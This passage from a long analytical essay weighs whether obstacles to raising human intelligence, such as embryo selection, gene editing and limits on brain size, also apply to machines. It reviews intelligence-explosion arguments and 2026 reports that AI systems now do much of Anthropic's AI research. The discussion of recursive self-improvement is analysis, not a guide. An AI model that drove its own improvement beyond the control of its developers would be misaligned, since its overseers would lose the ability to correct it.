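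Even with an average gain of 7 points, the result for any one child depends a great deal on chance. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the scores don't predict most of this variation. On these figures, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling only about 70% of the time. Karavani and colleagues also found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the large families they studied.

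The week before Nucleus launched its new score, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening in treatment.

### Editing many genes at once

Selection can use only the versions of genes that the parents already carry, whereas editing could add others. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled the effects of editing disease variants in an embryo and found that changing up to ten could reduce the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The paper predicts that the technology will arrive within the next three decades. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply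 in the same issue of Nature, argues that such editing carries considerable risk and uncertain benefits.

Ten edits would do much less for intelligence. A modest fall in genetic risk can keep many people below the threshold for diabetes, but intelligence has no such threshold. A common variant that explains 0.02% of the variance in IQ, which is typical of the stronger ones, adds about 0.3 points per copy. If the effects add up, ten such edits would add about 3 points, and a hundred would add about 30.

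Researchers would also need to know which variants to edit. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers, which have no effect themselves but lie close to a variant that does, so people usually inherit the two together. Selecting an embryo with the marker therefore usually selects the active variant too, but editing the marker alone would have no effect. Each edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

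*Methods for strong human germline engineering* includes a proposal to edit cells repeatedly before using them for reproduction. A laboratory could change some variants, grow the cells, keep those with the correct edits and repeat the process. The cells would also need the chemical marks that control when an embryo's genes switch on, which cells grown in a dish may lack. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

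### The case for a great deal of room

Nobody carries the best version of every gene that affects intelligence. To see how much room this could leave, suppose that people inherit *n* copies of such genes, that each copy has a chance *p* of being the worse version, and that all the effects are equal and add up. The average person has *np* worse copies, and the standard deviation of this number is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Someone with no worse copies would be

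√(*np* ÷ (1 − *p*))

genetic standard deviations above average. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.

With 20,000 copies and an even chance of each version, the answer is 141 standard deviations, or about 1,500 IQ points. The physicist Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, got more than 1,000 from a similar calculation in 2014. Such numbers are meaningless on an IQ scale, but they show that ordinary reproduction yields only a tiny part of what the existing variants could in principle produce, since the chance of drawing the better version 20,000 times in a row is practically zero.

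The room for improvement is much smaller if intelligence still varies mainly because of rare harmful mutations. In the earlier example, where the average person carries 20 damaged copies, someone with none would be 4.5 standard deviations above average, or about 47 points. *SRG 4* mentions a proposal to "spell-check" a genome by replacing its rare mutations with the usual versions. A gain of 47 points would still give an average person an IQ that only about one in 1,000 people now reaches.

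Animal breeding has produced changes on a similar scale. In 2014 Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chicken breeds from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Selection had made a typical modern chicken far heavier than any bird in the original flock, mostly by combining genetic variants that already existed.

Selective breeding can also change brains. In 2013 Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After only two generations, their relative brain sizes differed by 9%, and large-brained females did better in a test of telling numbers apart. Robert Tryon had earlier bred rats for how quickly they learned a maze. After about seven generations, nearly all of his "bright" rats did better than nearly all of his "dull" ones. But the bright rats were not consistently better at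 other tasks, so Tryon had probably improved something narrower than general intelligence.

### The case against

Genetic effects that add up within the normal range may not do so beyond it. Suppose a hundred genetic variants each slightly increase dopamine in the front of the brain. If most people have a little less than the best level, each variant will look helpful in a large study, yet someone with all hundred could have far too much dopamine.

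A commenter on *SRG 4* complains that geneticists treat each gene as having a separate effect, when that effect depends on which other genes a person carries. Others reply that methods that simply add up the effects of individual genes account for most of the inherited differences. The commenter also concedes that sexual reproduction favours genes that work well in many combinations, because every child receives a new mixture. This is a good reason to trust these methods for the mixtures people actually have, but a much weaker reason to trust them for extreme ones.

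By a rough calculation, the highest of 8 billion draws from a normal distribution should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, or about 68 IQ points if only genetic variation is counted. Somebody alive today therefore probably has variants that add up to such a gain. Shulman and Bostrom's limit for five rounds of selection is close to this, at 65 points. Their limit for ten rounds is almost twice as far above average, and there are no people at that level in whom to check whether the variants' effects still add up.

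Variants that raise intelligence may also have other effects. Modern meat chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to restrict the feed of breeding birds. Kotrschal's large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer young. The human evidence is more encouraging. Herasight compared its score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable links, including fewer symptoms of ADHD. But this analysis did not compare siblings, so some of the benefit may come from the children's families. It also covers only the normal range, so it could miss harms that appear beyond it, just as a study of ordinary chickens in 1957 could have missed the problems of modern meat chickens.

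Physical limits make it hard to improve a brain simply by enlarging it. Signals travel at about one metre per second along the thinnest nerve fibres, and at up to about 100 metres per second along thick ones with a fatty sheath. A brain with twice the volume is 26% wider, so signals have 26% further to go. In sheathed fibres, speed is roughly proportional to thickness, so the fibres would have to be 26% thicker for signals to arrive as quickly as before. A fibre that is 26% longer and 26% thicker takes up twice the volume (1.26³ ≈ 2). The thicker fibres would therefore fill all the extra space for wiring, leaving no room for more.

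Thinner fibres would save space, but Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that fibres much thinner than 0.1 micrometres would fire at random because so few molecular channels would carry their signals. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to that size.

Heat is a weaker limit. The brain produces about 20 watts of heat, and about three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through it each minute. The blood carries this heat away while warming by only about 0.4°C. A brain that used twice as much energy would stay just as cool if its blood flow also doubled.

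These limits do not show that human intelligence has reached its ceiling. People with very high IQs have only slightly larger brains on average, so most of their advantage must come from how their brains develop and work. The evidence gives good reason to expect that intelligence could rise several tens of IQ points above today's average. The case for 100 points or more is much weaker, because it relies on adding up effects in a range nobody has observed.

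### Why a possible gain can go unused

Selective breeding is a counterexample to the premise that people would already have used any easy gain. Francis Galton proposed breeding people for ability in the 1860s, and farmers had long known that breeding worked. But it is slow and coercive. In the twentieth century, governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in the name of eugenics, and few people now want to consider such a policy.

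Newer methods would need less coercion but are still slow. If a laboratory could start ten rounds of embryo selection today, the rounds would take about five years, and the first children would not be adults until around 2050. Finding out whether their genes caused harm in old age would take a lifetime. If a drug causes a bad reaction, researchers can notice within hours and stop giving it.

Laws and public opinion slow progress further. The United Kingdom allows embryo testing only for serious conditions. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* reports that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit using edited embryos to create children. Surveys collected in *Iterated embryo selection* found that 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were similarly negative before the first IVF baby was born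 in 1978 and improved greatly afterwards.

Even a legal and fairly cheap method has little effect if few people use it. About one in 40 American babies is born through IVF. If all their parents selected embryos for intelligence and each baby gained 5 IQ points, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by about an eighth of a point.

Large gains in human intelligence are therefore hard to achieve, in large part because children take years to grow up and it would be wrong to experiment on them. The difficulty doesn't necessarily mean that brains are near their limit, and neither obstacle applies to an engineer changing a computer program.

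## Whether difficulty in brains carries over to machines

The transfer premise cannot rest on long childhoods or the ethics of experimenting on children, so it needs other obstacles that brains and machines share. Bostrom relates recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, to the speed of progress in an equation that the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

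Suppose a research programme supplies 100 units of effort a year. If each extra point of ability takes 200 units in a brain and 4 units in a computer program, the brain gains half a point a year and the program gains 25. According to the transfer premise, if each point takes a lot of effort in brains, that is a reason to expect the same in programs.

Effort can also change as the system improves. A child born with a higher IQ needs about 25 years to become a researcher, while a better program can start helping its developers at once. Bostrom illustrates this with a model in which outsiders and the AI supply equal effort at the start, the AI's share grows with its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*,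 cites the model as an example of how much growth such forecasts assume. The table keeps the same starting point and varies only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

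These times show that low recalcitrance today matters much less than whether it stays low. They are not forecasts, because nobody has a unit of intelligence that gives "a thousand times as intelligent" a definite meaning.

Bostrom expects AI to be easy to improve, partly because a new system could spread onto spare computers and absorb the text people have already written. One objection in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* is that each of these gains can be made only once and may already have been made. If so, fast growth would have to come from a large rise in effort.

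### What engineers can do to a program

Engineers can enlarge a program by giving it more chips and more parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, while the size of a human brain is limited by the mother's pelvis at birth and by how much food one body can eat. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that better methods are also worth more in a larger program, just as a 1% improvement that costs $1 million is a bad deal for a $10 million company and a very good one for a $1 billion company.

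Making an exact copy of a program requires only the hardware to run it. As Gwern notes, producing a world-class Go player takes a search through millions of children and more than 15 years of training, while anyone with the files can install another copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. So developers need to succeed only once. But exact copies make the same mistakes, so they help most when they can divide up a task or when each tries something different.

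Nerve cells fire roughly a hundred times a second, so a person's brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence in that time, though billions of cells may work on each step. An ordinary processor takes more than a billion steps a second. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have made about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor takes a hundred trillion steps in a day. A remark involves far more thought than a processor step such as a multiplication, and he does not expect speed to be the main source of improvement. The number of steps a chip can take in sequence each second has barely grown since 2004.

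Developers can save a program, change it and restore the old version if the change does harm. Nobody can do this with a brain after surgery or with a gene-edited child. This freedom also lets developers escape the local optima that can trap evolution, because a program can stay broken for a month before it improves.

Testing a program is also cheaper than testing a drug. By the rule of thumb for drug trials, a trial would need about 3,600 people in each group to detect a gain of one IQ point, and no company would pay for that. To detect a rise in a program's success rate from 70% to 71%, developers need about 34,000 questions for each version, which they can run in hours without recruiting anybody. They can therefore find and keep very small gains. A hundred changes that each make training 1% more efficient would together make it 2.7 times as efficient. However, a program can do better on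 questions that resemble its practice material without becoming more capable in general. A change that helps a small model may also fail in a large one, which takes months and a great deal of money to train.

Programs can also share what they learn without putting it into words. During training, developers commonly give thousands of chips copies of the same network but different examples. Each chip calculates how the network's parameters should change based on its examples. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so all the copies benefit from examples that only one of them processed.

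Nvidia's Blackwell chips can each send about 7 trillion bits a second to neighbouring chips, while people speak at about 39 bits a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, which one such chip could send in a little over two seconds. Speaking that many bits would take about 13,000 years. The comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage, because a sentence can remind a listener of much that they already know, and many of the bits in a model are redundant. Copying parameters also works only between networks with the same design. Separately built models have different internal codes, much as two brains do, and usually have to exchange text.

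### What human evolution suggests about further gains

These advantages would be worth little if each gain in intelligence were vastly harder than the last. Yudkowsky treats this as the central question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the output doubled every two minutes. If that average is below 1, the reaction dies out. Similarly, if every improvement in an AI led to further improvements half as large, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Yudkowsky claims only that a small difference in this ratio can determine whether a process dies out or grows explosively, not that minds behave like uranium.

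He looks for evidence in human ancestry. It took about two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and slightly less to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each step had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second would have taken 20 million years. Named fossils are arbitrary markers, but brain size also rose at a steady or increasing pace over most of this period.

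Human brains became more efficient and also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though larger brains use a lot of energy. Extra thinking must therefore have remained useful. If it had been of little use, mutations that let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue should have led to smaller brains that needed less food. Similarly, a household with well-lit rooms spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs, unless it values extra light enough to use much more of it.

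Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, which could have hidden falling returns. Yudkowsky replies that it could hide only so much, because mutations with tiny benefits usually die out. A better objection is that selection depends on how many children an individual has, and being slightly more able than rivals can bring many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some degree. He also accepts that brains have not recently been under strong pressure to grow, since Neanderthals' brains may have been larger than ours. The evolutionary record is good evidence that difficulty did not rise steeply on the way to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about difficulty beyond that level.

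If most of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from sharing knowledge through language, it may have been a one-time gain that a larger brain could not repeat. Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species has already gained most of what sharing can offer, because people still cannot copy a skill from one head to another. Programs can copy skills to each other, so machines may get another gain from sharing even if he is wrong about brains.

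This is compatible with Algernon's law, because evolution could keep finding improvements over millions of years even if no simple, major one was available at any moment.

### Evolution and engineers

Yudkowsky argues that improving minds should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, which cannot plan, loses most helpful mutations by chance and spreads the rest slowly. Engineers can consider a whole design, foresee a fault and fix it before building anything.

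In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says that natural selection never produced animals with steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them. Engineers nevertheless build skyscrapers and cars. Freely rotating wheels do exist in nature, but only at the scale of molecules, such as the motors that turn bacteria's tails. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, such wheels evolved three times.

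Steel bones are the weaker example. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a forum post, points out that hard crystals crack easily, and that engineers usually get strength by setting strong fibres in a more flexible material. Bone is a composite of this kind. It is about as strong as ordinary steel of the same weight, and it repairs itself. Even wheels, the stronger example, are of little use without roads. So some designs may be missing from nature because they would not have helped, and not only because evolution could not reach them.

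Some things are harder for engineers than for evolution. A bacterium can make a complete copy of itself in under an hour, while no factory can copy itself at all. But the wheel shows that evolution's failure to produce a design is poor evidence that engineers will fail. This weakens the transfer premise where it relies on evolution, though engineers may still meet difficulties that evolution never had.

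Evolution's success also does not show that intelligence is easy to produce, because observers exist only on planets where it succeeded, even if it failed on a billion others. Yudkowsky compares this to people who must open five difficult locks in five hours. The few who succeed will have been lucky with every lock, so it is hard to tell from their times which was hardest. He thinks the steps from early mammals to humans happened too quickly for any of them to have been that difficult, but an earlier step, such as the origin of complex cells, could have been extremely improbable.

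### The proportionality thesis

Even if machines are easier to improve than brains, an intelligence explosion also depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose developers build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the AI can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and the 25th AI in the series would be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the developers. If each percentage gain is instead half the previous one, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and intelligence levels off at about 21% above that of the developers. Both series start with a machine that is more intelligent than its makers, so Good's argument that such a machine could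 design a better one does not settle which series would follow.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, expresses the thesis as an equation in which intelligence grows at a constant percentage rate, so the time needed for a given increase depends on that rate. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, the same increase takes 20 years.

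Chalmers thought denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion. Two years later, he was disappointed that none of the 27 commentators on his paper had concentrated on this objection.

### Obstacles that belong to the problem

The best argument that difficulty in brains carries over to machines rests on difficulties that don't come from biology. If a task is hard in itself, it will be hard for machines too.

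Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that many computing problems need far more than twice the work when they double in size. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began simulating molecules in the 1950s, yet they still cannot exactly simulate molecules with more than a few electrons. The table shows how much larger a problem someone can solve with a trillion times more computing power, where *N* is the problem's size.

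| How the work grows | Size of problem that becomes solvable |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *N* | A trillion times larger |
| As *N*² | A million times larger |
| As *N*³ | Ten thousand times larger |
| As 2^*N* | Larger by about 40 units |

Naam then supposes that designing a mind is an *N*² problem and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Twice the ability produces a design only √2 times better, so the AI's successor is about 40% more intelligent than the AI. The next gain is 19%, the one after that is 9%, and all the gains together only double the first AI's intelligence. The proportionality thesis fails here because each gain is half the last on a logarithmic scale. But this result depends entirely on designing minds being an *N*² problem, and Naam gives no evidence that it is.

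Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, made a similar case in a 2018 blog post about chess. Over more than 30 years, computing power grew exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like chess, intelligence would grow only a little faster than a straight line. But the rating scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A straight-line rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so the chess record can support either side, depending on which measure matters for designing AI.

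Many kinds of research also show diminishing returns. Thorstad compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 newly approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research has declined similarly. Thorstad also warns against extending a growth curve into the future. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth has slowed and the population is a little over 8 billion.

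Thorstad's examples, such as Intel, come from fields that had to recruit people to do research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if software did the research instead, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

Slow experiments would hold up even a very fast thinker. Yudkowsky suggests judging how much they limit a field by whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, which implies that the speed of their researchers' thinking limits their progress. Particle accelerators and large telescopes run on full schedules, so physicists who thought twice as fast would mostly spend the extra time waiting. Mathematics needs almost no experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments are programs but large ones take months.

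Yudkowsky's guesses show how uncertain this is. His estimate for researchers with much faster brains left only 2% of their time for waiting. But he also guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, which in the same bottleneck formula means computing takes up 80% of the time. Both guesses can be right only if thinking and computing can partly replace each other, for instance if researchers plan more carefully when computing is scarce.

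He also considered the argument that if pure thought could predict protein shapes, molecular factories would soon follow. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins, but no such factories appeared. AlphaFold had learned from more than 100,000 structures laboratories worked out over decades, and biologists still have to make and test the proteins they design. A much more capable AI might need fewer tests, but this example favours the sceptics.

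Generality may come at the expense of skill, too. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every conceivable problem, and Chollet used it to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered with a coin. One program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another starts at 50% and learns, giving heads a chance of

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

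If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the specialist does better at first, but after 73 heads in 100 flips the learner's estimate is 72.5%. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the learner's estimate soon approaches that figure, while the specialist's stays wrong. The learner needs only a few dozen flips here because the coin follows a regular pattern, as much of the real world does. In larger systems, a specialist can also need much less computation, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. But a general program can use a calculator when it needs one, whereas a brain of fixed size has to divide its tissue among its abilities.

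### Gwern's reply and a test of it

Gwern accepts that many problems get steeply harder as they grow, but denies that this makes AI weak. People seldom need the exact solutions that theorems about difficulty address. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is very hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. AlphaFold likewise predicts protein structures without exactly simulating the atoms. One program can also be a thousand times faster than another even when the difficulty grows at the same rate for both, and an AI that runs short of computing power can get more.

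He also objects to an early version of Naam's calculation, in which the AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. This cannot be right, since the AI could copy itself. The objection does not apply to Naam's corrected version, which has gains of 40% and 19%. More computing raises Naam's ceiling, but each further gain takes more computing than the last. If each doubling of intelligence takes four times the computing, ten doublings take about a million times as much. A commenter on Gwern's essay adds that computational difficulty is still a decent guide in practice, since it correctly classes sorting a list as easy and simulating quantum mechanics as hard.

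Gwern argues that a small advantage can have large effects. He calculates that Komodo, the best chess program of 2016, would win 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and therefore 99.8% of five-game matches. But this counts a 94% expected score as a win rate, which ignores draws, and a gap of 476 rating points is not small. A fairer example is a player who wins 55% of games against an otherwise equal opponent and loses 45%, again ignoring draws. This edge is worth 35 rating points, about what chess players gained on modafinil when the researchers left out games lost on time.

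| Games in the match | Chance that the slightly better player wins it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

So Gwern is right that a slight edge can decide a contest, provided the contest has many rounds and the edge persists. Trading in financial markets and competition between companies over years are both like this.

Designing a better AI is a different kind of task, because a lead over rivals brings no reward in itself. If a design needs an insight that is out of reach, being 5% closer to it than anyone else achieves nothing. Yudkowsky makes the same point about protein folding, where a slightly cleverer solver gets only a slightly better answer. Gwern's reply therefore refutes the claim that AI must have little effect on the world if difficulty rises steeply. It is much weaker against Naam's claim that self-improvement would slow down, which the replies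 about approximation and extra computing address more directly.

### Which obstacles carry over

Yudkowsky credits Robin Hanson with a useful habit. Whenever someone describes an obstacle for people, Hanson asks why AI would not face a similar one, and whenever someone describes an advantage for AI, he asks why people lack it.

| Obstacle | Does it affect machines? |
|---|---|
| Size of the skull and supply of food | No, though chips and electricity cost money |
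| Decades to raise each new mind | No, after the first copy |
| Harm to the people in experiments | No, unless the program itself can suffer or does damage outside the test |
| Changes that nobody can undo | No, while developers keep a saved version |
| Slow speech between minds | Only between systems of different designs |
| Trade-offs between abilities | Partly, since a program can grow or use specialist tools |
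| Poor understanding of how the mind works | Largely, since trained networks are also hard to interpret |
| Good ideas getting harder to find | Yes |
| Steeply rising computation | Yes, where approximations don't help |
| Experiments in the physical world | Yes |

Smart drugs have failed mostly because of obstacles that don't apply to machines, such as the difficulty of testing many substances on healthy people. Poor understanding of the brain also held researchers back, but AI developers can partly make up for poor understanding with easy trial and error. The obstacles that limit groups of people are also mostly specific to humans.

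The obstacles that carry over to machines are serious, but the evidence for them comes from chips, chemistry and the cost of research. It would be just as strong if somebody had invented a pill that added 50 IQ points. A sceptic about superintelligence would therefore do better to argue from that evidence than from the lack of such a pill.

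## How hard it has been to raise machine intelligence

If every kind of mind were hard to improve, machines should have become more capable only slowly. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the last step of the argument could still be true. But engineers have spent years making machines more intelligent, and we can look at what that took. The main method is simple to describe, but it took a long time to find and was very expensive to carry out.

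### A simple method that was slow to find

ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are large neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. During training, the network processes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that it would give the actual next token a higher probability next time. This stage, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens. Scaling means using the same method with a larger network, more text and more computing power.

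OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of the company behind ChatGPT, describes most other techniques in AI as ways to harness the intelligence that this process produces. Developers follow its progress with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = average of −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls by about 11% each time developers use ten times as much computing power, as long as the network and the data grow too. At that rate, cutting the loss by a fifth takes almost 90 times as much computing power.

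Those are steep diminishing returns, but small falls in the loss have greatly changed what the models can do. The table gives OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict code they did not see in training. The probabilities are *e*^(−loss), a kind of average of *p*.

| Model | Loss | Probability given to the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
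| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt problems, often ones with answers that a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to good answers. Reasoning models come from this stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that show how much this stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of many tests, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

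All this is easy to describe but took a long time to find. Frank Rosenblatt built a simple neural network in the late 1950s, and the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, dates from 2017. Much of that time was spent waiting for faster computers. In 2010 a sceptic about machine intelligence could have cited half a century of disappointing neural networks, much as sceptics about weight-loss drugs once cited a century of weak pills.

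Scaling seemed to stall for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites headlines from late 2024 that declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model, such as reasoning. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly again in 2026.

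Smaller improvements have been much easier to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times faster, or about 4% each. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail. Drug trials are far too expensive for anyone to look for gains this small.

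### What it costs

Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. By comparison, most trials of ways to make healthy people cleverer have had a few dozen volunteers.

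The need for far larger training runs explains only part of the difficulty of raising machine intelligence. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Transformer had put the next step in the old scaling trend at 10²⁷. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. AI companies also need a great deal of it to serve their customers.

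Once an AI has reached a given level of ability, matching it quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

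How fast the cost of a given level of performance falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes earlier estimates that range from threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance. All these figures describe the cost of matching what earlier models could already do. That cost has been falling even as companies pay more to build each new leading model.

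Raising machine intelligence has been hard in that it takes enormous sums of money. The argument from drugs gives no reason to think the expense would stop anyone. Investors have been willing to pay because each advance has brought in customers, whereas nobody has had a comparable way to turn money into human intelligence.

### What the money has bought

Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude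 did not find the proof alone, but generations of the best mathematicians had failed to find one without help like Claude's.

In a few years, the AI systems that Alpöge used went from holding a conversation to helping prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics. No drug or network described so far has improved human reasoning by a similar amount. Modafinil might win a chess player one extra point in twenty games, if the player has enough time on the clock.

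Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can check the answer, but a superintelligence would need much more than mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI ability began to rise faster around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, though it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Ramez Naam, who argued in 2014 that the singularity was further off than it appeared, makes a stronger case in a newer essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than standard tests suggest. Forecasters measure a task's length by how long it would take a person. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied.

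Naam's evidence counts against predictions that superintelligence is a year or two away. It is much weaker evidence that machine intelligence is hard to improve, because the models are still getting better at everyday work, though more slowly than at tests.

### Whether AI now helps to improve AI

Caplan doubted superintelligence partly because clever people do not make themselves cleverer. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds that Claude has some part in more than 90% of the work.

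Claude has also become better at specific jobs of this kind. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But a test problem may leave much more room for improvement than code that experts have already refined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates how much more they achieved.

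An intelligence explosion depends on whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of this question so far, is based on 11 weeks of research at Anthropic with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

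According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it regards this number as very uncertain. The speed-up is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7. If METR is right, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace.

Employees gave a much larger figure in informal polls, guessing that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They may still be consistent with its own estimate, because of the bottlenecks that Chollet described. If half of the research process became 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, stayed the same, the whole process would become about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

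Outsiders cannot check METR's explanation of the speed-up because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

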